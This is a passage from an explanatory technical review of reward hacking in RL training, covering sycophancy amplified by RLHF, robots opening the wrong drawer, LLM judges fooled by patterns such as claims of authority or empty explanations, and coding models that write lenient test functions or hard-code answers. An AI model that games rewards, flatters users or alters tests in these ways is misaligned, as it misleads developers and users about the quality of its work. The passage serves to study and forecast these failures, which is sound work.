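KL-penalized training maximizes the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. As stated earlier, the best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this rule, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Write the reweighted policy as

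π_τ(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/τ) over the starting policy's outputs. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ · log(π_τ(y) / π₀(y)) + τ · log Z

Now average both sides over the outputs of any policy π, and subtract τ times the KL divergence of π from π₀. The terms in π₀ cancel:

average score − τ · KL(π from π₀) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π from π_τ)

The term τ · log Z is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_τ. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and e^(r/τ) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring output.

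To get from single outputs to kinds, add up the probabilities. If a kind c has a share p₀(c) of the starting policy's outputs, its new share is

p_τ(c) = p₀(c) × (average of e^(r/τ) within c) / (average of e^(r/τ) over all outputs)

Under weak optimization, τ is large compared with the scores and e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ. The share is then multiplied by approximately

1 + (average score of c − average score of all outputs) / τ

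A kind of output therefore becomes more common when its average score exceeds the average for the alternatives, even if it doesn't outscore the good outputs.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct and score 3, 20% are flattering and score 2, and 60% are weak and score 0. The average score is 1.

| Policy | Correct | Flattering | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 20% | 60% |
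| τ = 5 | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| τ = 2 | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| τ = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| τ = 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 1% |

The reward model ranks every correct answer above every flattering one, but flattering answers become more common at first because they replace weak answers. Their share grows until the policy's average score reaches 2, at about τ = 1.7, and then declines.

In this example, all answers of a kind have the same score. When scores vary within a kind, strong optimization gives most of the weight to that kind's highest-scoring answers, so the kind with the lower average can become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct such a case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which I adapt here with the roles reversed. Half of the answers are good and score 1. The other half are bad, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 10. The bad answers average only 0.1, so weak optimization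 makes them rarer. But once τ falls below about 2.6, they outnumber the good ones, and at τ = 1 they make up 99% of the output.

A developer who plans to optimize hard should therefore compare the averages of e^(r/τ) at the intended τ rather than the average scores. The averages of e^(r/τ) depend heavily on a few high-scoring outputs, which a sample can miss. In the example, a sample of 100 bad answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the high-scoring ones.

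Shapira and colleagues prove a similar rule for best-of-n, with different weights. Each answer is weighted by F^(n−1), where F is the share of the starting policy's outputs that it outscores. A kind of answer becomes more common when its average weight is higher than that of the other answers. At n = 2, this compares average percentile ranks. At n = 1,000, answers below the top 1% have almost no weight.

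### Flattery in language models

Shapira and colleagues developed these results to explain why language models often become more sycophantic after RLHF. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, the change in that probability is

p(1 − p) × (average of e^(r/τ) for agreeing answers − the same average for correcting answers) / Z

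When a policy almost never agrees with the false belief, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, so a small difference in scores has little effect.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in scores to the labels. If the reward model can match the annotators' preferences exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average when the log-odds of an annotator preferring agreement to correction are positive on average. The side that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average score. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% do so 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins in log-odds. They conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not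 test this.

The experiments used factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

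The researchers then ran best-of-n with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the rule, but they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers, so some success was to be expected. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting policy, but they didn't use the score differences to predict that result prompt by prompt.

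The measured differences may partly reflect tone. The language model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, one to support the user and the other to put accuracy first, and a reward model might prefer the more encouraging style.

The formula also suggests a correction. Subtracting a penalty of

τ × log(average of e^(r/τ) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

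from the score of every agreeing answer, whenever this is positive, keeps agreement at its starting rate. In the earlier table, a penalty of 0.25 points would hold flattery at 20% for τ = 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all policies that don't increase agreement, the penalized one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. They did not train a model with it. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

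### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The most direct test of the rule comes from robotics. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers against reward models that judge from camera images whether the robot followed an instruction. In their main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Opening the upper drawer instead is a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Five training runs against a reward model called Robometer raised success by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Five runs that rewarded actual completion, as measured by the simulator, raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought training against Robometer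 was going well and missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

The result also held on a physical robot without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, the policy trained on completion in 10.0%, and the policy trained with Robometer in 24.2%. In simulation, training with a different reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased both success and wrong-object failures.

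Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. Its AUROC, the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.85. Between successes and wrong-object failures, however, it was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Wrong-object failures were 17% of all failures. The other 83% were mostly attempts that made no progress, which Robometer easily distinguished from successes. Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Aggregate accuracy can therefore be high despite a serious error when easy cases dominate the test.

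The average scores were a clearer warning. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the overall average, so the rule predicts that both should become more common and that failures that made little progress should become less common. Luo and colleagues also rescored the attempts with the instruction changed to name the top drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so its scores evidently reflected the action but not which drawer the instruction named.

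### A four-step check

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Raise a flag if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

In their studies, scoring the starting policy's outputs took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically, and a person can label a physical robot's attempts by watching the videos.

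Choosing which outcomes to compare takes some knowledge of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so Luo and colleagues compared these failures with the average of all attempts. They also studied a stacking task, in which the robot must place a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so learning to favor one position meant stacking the target more often and the decoy less often, or the reverse. They therefore compared decoy stacks with target stacks.

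Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. With a near-red decoy in the favored position, the starting policy's decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and its target stacks 0.55. The check therefore predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, and training raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the check predicted no increase, and training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88%.

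After the swap, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts but below the 0.73 for target stacks. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would therefore have raised a false alarm. Even with correct scores, a developer can make the wrong prediction by misjudging which outputs compete with each other.

The table lists all nine studies. "Original" means the main starting policy for the drawer task, and "pre-optimized" means a starting policy whose earlier training used learned rewards.

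| Setting | Reward | Wrong-object average | Competing average | Predicted growth | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, original | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, original | Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, pre-optimized | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
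| Drawer, original | Repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favored position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

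(An asterisk marks a prediction that the researchers made after training. The rise from 14% to 16% was no larger than under training on actual completion.)

All nine predictions were right, and the researchers made seven of them before training. Coin flips would get all seven right less than 1% of the time. The studies overlap a good deal, though, since they cover two tasks and most use Robometer or a modified version of it.

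The rule predicted the direction of changes better than their size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts by e^(r/τ) and compared the resulting shares of each outcome with those after training. For Robometer on the original drawer policy, the rule predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, and the measured increase was 10.2 points. For a classifier trained to recognize success, it predicted a 33.3-point gain in success, and the measured gain was 15.9 points. The researchers chose τ to match the gain in score that training had reached, so these figures aren't pure forecasts.

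A simplified version of the experiment, in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen controller, matched the theory more closely. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. In some of these runs, wrong-object failures had the highest scores. In one of them, these failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

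### Repairing the reward

If the check indicates a problem, optimizing more gently may not be enough. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures became more common with each checkpoint as training moved the policy away from its starting point, which suggests that gentler optimization would only slow the increase in failures.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its initial position, re-rendered the camera images and scored those. An attempt that opens only the upper drawer then appears to have accomplished nothing. The method doesn't require labels or retraining the reward model.

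When the decoy was in the favored position, training on the repaired reward eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, it performed about as well as training on actual completion. On the physical robot, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%, less than half the rate after ordinary Robometer training, and the success rate was about the same.

Two controls help explain why the repair worked. Rendering the images again without moving anything back still led to 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, so the new images alone made no difference. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object had moved was too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer attempts had also nudged another drawer. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512. The repair needs a simulator that can restore each object separately, which limits where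 developers can use it.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

A reward model may have many flaws, and a policy can exploit one only if it produces the right kind of output to begin with. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = how often the starting policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

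Multiplying this by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

The judges were language models that compared an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim that the answer was correct. In one setting, the policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted 61% of these. The policy gave an empty explanation in 0.6% of responses, and the judge accepted 90% of these. With 256 responses per step, claims of authority earned about 3.3 rewards per step and empty explanations about 1.4. The policy exploited claims of authority first, although the judge rejected them more often than it rejected empty explanations.

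Only 19 of the 1.5-billion-parameter starting policy's 174,760 responses naturally contained any of the 14 patterns under study, so Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to the examples used in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They divided the patterns into three groups, with each pattern in a group making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these frequencies among the groups across three versions of the starting policy, so that each pattern appeared at every frequency while the judges stayed the same. This separates the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of the judges' acceptance of it, which might be correlated in ordinary training data.

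The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false acceptance rate was exploited first in 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often was exploited first in 2.

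False acceptance predicted whether the policy would exploit a given pattern at all nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.97. The main advantage of exposure is therefore in identifying which flaw a developer should worry about first. The 12 successes are also not fully independent, because those runs came from only three fine-tuned starting policies.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was misleading. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited another with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

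Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. In six, they inserted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would replace it in three of these runs, and false acceptance in none of them. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern.

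The failed prediction fits the earlier rule about averages. Exposure favored a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall. The pattern therefore earned hardly more reward than a normal answer, and training barely reinforced it. An alternative score, the false acceptance rate minus the acceptance rate for ordinary outputs, also ranked the exploited pattern first in all 12 main runs, but it still ranked the eventual winner second in this blocked run.

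Comparison with the group also explains why the policy exploited judges only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of its responses to hard problems and more than 60% of its responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore scored further above the group average on hard problems, and carried more than twice the weight in training.

### Later takeovers

A prediction based on the starting policy's outputs applies only to the beginning of training. In six of the runs, another pattern later passed the exploitation threshold, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more often than the original winner.

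In one run, the policy began exploiting the claim of authority at step 50 and the empty explanation at step 70. By step 300, the empty explanation had replaced the claim of authority. Early on, both patterns did better than the average answer, and the claim of authority was rewarded more often because the policy produced it more often. As it spread, the average acceptance rate in each group rose toward 61%, the rate for the claim of authority, which then had little advantage over the average. The empty explanation still did better than average because it was accepted 90% of the time.

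For the later pattern to take over, the policy must also keep producing it. In another run with the same judge and the same pair of patterns, the empty explanation had disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the claim of authority remained dominant. Ranking the patterns by exposure before training would have given the same order in both runs.

### Failures these methods can miss

The largest practical limitation is that someone has to name the kinds of failure beforehand. Luo and colleagues knew that the policy might open the wrong drawer, and Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns that earlier research had identified. If a developer puts a dangerous kind of failure into a broad category of "other failures", the category's many low scores will hide it. Reading the highest-scoring outputs may suggest what to look for. Luo and colleagues collected nearly 21,000 drawer attempts before and during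 training, and 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

Reweighting also can't reveal a behavior that the sample doesn't contain, and a few hundred outputs can easily miss a rare failure. One or two examples would still give a poor estimate of the failure's average score. Reinforcement learning can also build up behavior that was practically absent at the start, which is one reason Luo and colleagues describe the rule as only a first approximation for full training.

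The experiments also used small models. The drawer controller had about 250 million trainable parameters, and the loophole study trained a single language model for 300 steps on problems with integer answers. A larger policy might find exploits outside the 14 patterns the researchers could detect.

The experiments inserted the patterns at artificial rates, which makes it harder to judge how often such loopholes would matter in practice. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained inserted patterns, and none of the three comparison runs without inserted patterns led to exploitation. The six runs with two patterns used a smaller share, but still far more than the policy produced naturally.

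Measuring the starting policy's outputs isn't enough to predict when a failure will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a coding model that cheated more often before training could take longer to reach the point where cheating dominated. They also found that the same starting policy behaved very differently when they changed the problem order, the learning rate or the number of samples.

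## Forecasts from small optimization runs

Scoring the starting policy's outputs can suggest which flaw a policy will exploit first, but not how far a developer can optimize against the reward model before the true reward falls. To estimate that, the developer can run a smaller experiment, use a trusted standard to measure how the true reward changes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned run. The experiment can use a smaller reward model, fewer comparisons, a smaller policy or less optimization. A curve that extrapolates well along one of these dimensions may fail along another.

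### Two curves from a gold reward model

Human judgment is a poor standard for this purpose because people are expensive and can't score outputs fast enough to keep up with a training run. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used a synthetic standard for that reason.

Gao and colleagues introduced the usual design. Their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a language model against each proxy. They could plot the whole rise and fall of the gold score because the gold model could score outputs at any stage.

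Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score, in standard deviations, followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise in the scores mainly lowers α, while β mostly reflects the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data.

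"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula still fitted when best-of-n was later extended to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which makes this a true advance prediction. For reinforcement learning, the paper checked whether a curve fitted to the early part of the data matched the rest, but the formula had been chosen after all the data was seen.

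The coefficients also changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore fit the curve to results from several small reward models and predict the best gold score from optimizing against a larger one. Gao and colleagues found no equally regular pattern for the amount of training data.

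### Where the gold score peaks

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The maximum gain is α²/(4β). One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain there is 1.25 standard deviations.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
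|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stops at n = 100 loses little and avoids most of the risk of going too far.

Finding the peak from very small runs is harder, because β has little effect at first. Suppose a developer measures the gain at n = 4 and n = 16, and the second measurement is 0.05 standard deviations too high, which is about the standard error with 400 gold labels. The fitted curve then peaks at 12.5 nats instead of the true 6.25 and predicts a gain of 1.68 there. The actual gain at 12.5 nats would be about 1.03.

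For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its position is even more sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 1, it is at 20 nats if β = 0.40 and at 13 nats if β = 0.44. Even so, if β is really 0.44, stopping at 20 nats achieves 97% of the maximum gain.

### How far a set of comparisons goes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Here M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows.

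Their mathematical model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. For any policy that learns about the rewards only from the comparisons,

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first half of the proof applies the earlier KL bound to the true reward instead of the proxy error. A policy within K nats of one that does not depend on the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K).

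M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing another response yields only the average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates, and the highest of N independent normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N).

Suppose M is 300,000 and one response in a thousand is relevant. The data supports a budget of at most log 601, or 6.4 nats. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit rises to 8.7 nats. The increase is about log 10, or 2.3 nats, regardless of p, as long as 2pM is large. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, the developer could then use an n ten times as large, but the maximum gain would rise by only 17%.

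These figures are upper limits. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to the limit by comparing every pair within a small set of responses, but the usable budget then grows by only half as much, about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in M. Their theory doesn't predict a decline, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. With such a proxy, a larger budget eventually stops helping but never hurts. A real reward model extrapolates to responses nobody compared, which can make it do worse than this, or better, since similar responses often have similar rewards.

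The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95% to 96%.

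The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't determine the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well as √(log M) without noise (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noise. Over this range, each is nearly a linear function of the other. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they support the rule for choosing K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

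### Simulating a training run

These curves describe average quality, but a developer may also want to know at which training step a known exploit will become common. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 "recipes", or combinations of model, problem order, learning rate and number of answers per problem. In the main environment, the model could get full reward by writing its own lenient version of the function that tests its code. In the other environment, it could hard-code the answers to the visible examples. The onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers use the exploit.

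The SimHack simulator tracks how likely each problem is to get a correct answer, a cheating answer or some other answer, without training a language model.

1. Estimate these probabilities from the starting policy's answers.
2. Take the next problems in the planned order and draw simulated answers.
3. Weight each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem.
4. Update the probabilities for all problems, using coefficients fitted to real runs.
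5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the planned run.

The update in step 4 has one part that strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and another that spreads behavior between problems, so cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely. Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then predicted the onset in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight unseen recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Predicting from five real runs of each target recipe was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between repetitions of the same recipe.

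One of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because cheating never reached 50% and the researchers then recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so a developer comparing many recipes could save a lot of computing. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, cheating began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier cheating than many of the alternatives.

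The savings depend on how similar the small and large runs are. SimHack requires reference runs in the same environment, a target recipe that draws on the same set of problems, and good estimates of rare behavior. For the main environment, Deng and colleagues sampled the starting policy 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, or about a million answers.

### Predicting which exploit and predicting when

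Deng and colleagues found that the starting policy's rate of cheating doesn't determine the onset. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which exposure identified the first exploited pattern in nearly every run where exploitation occurred.

Both findings can be true. Exposure ranked patterns within a run, where the learning rate, problems and number of answers were the same for every pattern, whereas Deng and colleagues compared onsets between runs in which these conditions differed.

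A simple approximation makes the difference clearer:

onset step ≈ rewarded exploits needed / rewarded exploits per step

The step at which the policy starts exploiting a pattern is roughly the number of rewards the pattern must first collect divided by the rewards it earns per step, which exposure estimates. In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. Suppose a recipe requires 400. Exploitation then begins at about step 80 for a pattern that earns five rewards per step, and at about step 200 for one that earns two. If another recipe has a much lower learning rate and requires 2,000 rewards, exploitation of a pattern that earns five per step begins at about step 400. Exposure still ranks the patterns within each recipe, but a pattern with higher exposure in one recipe can be exploited later than a pattern with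 lower exposure in another.

In the exposure study, exploitation of a pattern with an exposure of only 1.92 rewards per step grew rapidly on hard problems, whereas patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never took hold on easy problems, because each accepted exploit had a much smaller effect on training there. In the main experiment's hard-problem runs, exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. But in the six runs with only two inserted patterns, it began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, even though ranking the patterns by exposure gave the correct order.

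A pattern can also spread for reasons unrelated to its own reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added an artificial bonus to a judge's scores for features such as particular words or self-praise. Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training generally took over sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers and took over last on both datasets. A developer could measure the association between a feature and answer quality in the first 60 steps of a run, before exploitation began in any of these experiments.

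### Gold models and detectors as stand-ins for people

Gao and colleagues measure error against a gold reward model, so the gold model's own mistakes never count as errors. They acknowledge that their curves leave out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. A proxy may agree with a gold model more than with people, in which case the experiment would underestimate the damage from optimizing against the proxy.

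*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how uncertain it can be to substitute a gold model for human judgment. Its gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories trained on Reddit votes, agreed with 79% of held-out vote-based labels on stories written by people, but this doesn't show that it could judge stories from an optimized policy. The paper compared smaller judges that gave only a verdict with judges that reasoned first. The gold model rated the policies from verdict-only judges higher in seven of eight settings. When a different judge compared a sample of the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

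The gold model also gave high ratings to repetitive output. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A reader of several stories would notice this, but the gold model compared stories two at a time.

One partial solution is to check whether the gap between two judges' scores grows, instead of trusting either score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores outputs throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always scores half a point too high, the gap stays constant, so the error isn't mistaken for reward hacking. But the gap can also stay constant when both judges share a bias whose effect grows during training. If both give an extra point for lists, and lists rise from 10% to 90% of answers, the bias raises both average scores by 0.8 points and the gap doesn't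 change.

Human ratings can replace the gold model if the optimization is very gentle. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for a small KL divergence K, reweighting a fixed pool of outputs by e^(r/τ) gives

gain ≈ A√K + BK

where A is √2 times the correlation between scores and human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. This is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues with A as α and −B as β. The coefficient B depends on how good the outputs with extreme scores are, so two reward models with the same correlation can have different curves.

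Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from outputs that several people had rated, then predicted the gain on other outputs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average error at 0.10 nats was 0.012 points, compared with an average gain of 0.068. But 0.10 nats is very little optimization, since even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19. The peak in the earlier example occurs at more than 60 times the largest divergence they checked. When they trained a language model, it achieved only about half of the ideal gain at the same divergence, as measured by a second reward model.

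A detector of known exploits avoids some of these problems because it doesn't have to judge overall quality. SimHack's detector runs the code and applies fixed rules. Its rule for hard-coded answers counts a solution as cheating only if it passes every visible example and fails every other test. A solution that hard-codes the examples and happens to pass one other test goes into the "other" category, so the measured onset may be later than the real one.

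Detecting exploitation is less reliable when no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues tested two monitors that examined training steps separately, and each missed the exploitation in three of six runs. An AI agent that could compare early and late outputs found it in all six, though its estimate of when exploitation began was sometimes off by dozens of steps. The agent worked from training logs, so a developer could use it to label exploitation in a small run but not to predict when exploitation will begin in a run that hasn't started.

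### Flaws that small runs never meet

Extrapolation assumes that the larger run will have the same kinds of error. Suppose one output in 100,000 is worthless but gets the highest score. Best-of-1,000 returns such an output about 1% of the time, which barely changes the curve, but best-of-60,000 returns one 45% of the time. Gao and colleagues predicted results successfully over this range, which suggests that no flaw of this kind dominated their results, but another reward model could have one.

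A more capable policy may also produce exploits that a smaller one never would. The evidence on policy size is limited and mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues found that, with a judge that reasoned before judging, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. Smaller policies were still near their best when the record ended, around step 460. These results don't directly contradict each other, because one study measured KL divergence and the other training steps, and their training methods differed. But a developer who used the small policies in the second study to decide when to stop would have trained the largest one for far too long.

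SimHack's successful transfer from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters doesn't resolve this, because both models faced the same loopholes. If the larger model had cheated in a new way that the detector didn't recognize, SimHack would have had no data for predicting how that cheating would grow. A curve for average success can also miss a new failure. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, success and wrong-drawer failures rose together, so a forecast based on success alone would have looked encouraging.

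Gao and colleagues didn't expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can, possibly because of an abrupt change that smaller experiments would not reveal. During the larger run, a developer can check a forecast by collecting gold labels on new outputs and comparing them with the predicted curve. This can reveal a failed forecast partway through the run, but not before optimization begins.

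## What AI developers have reported from practice

Most of the experiments described so far were designed to study reward errors. Developers of commercial chatbots encounter the same errors while training models they intend to release, and some have published what they checked and what they missed.

### Anthropic's split-data test

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic trained an early chatbot. The researchers fitted reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. The most rigorous test, in their view, was to have crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training, but that was slow and expensive, so they also devised a test that needed no new labels.

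"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then optimized a policy against the first model and used the second only to score the policy's outputs. The two models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave the outputs a higher average score than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

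The test is like an ensemble of two in which the policy optimizes against only one member. The first model's error is s + a and the second's is s + b, where s is the part they share. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels s and leaves a − b. Optimization pushes the policy toward answers with a large a, but not particularly toward answers with a large b. If b stays near zero on average, the average gap shows how much the policy has exploited quirks of the first half of the data.

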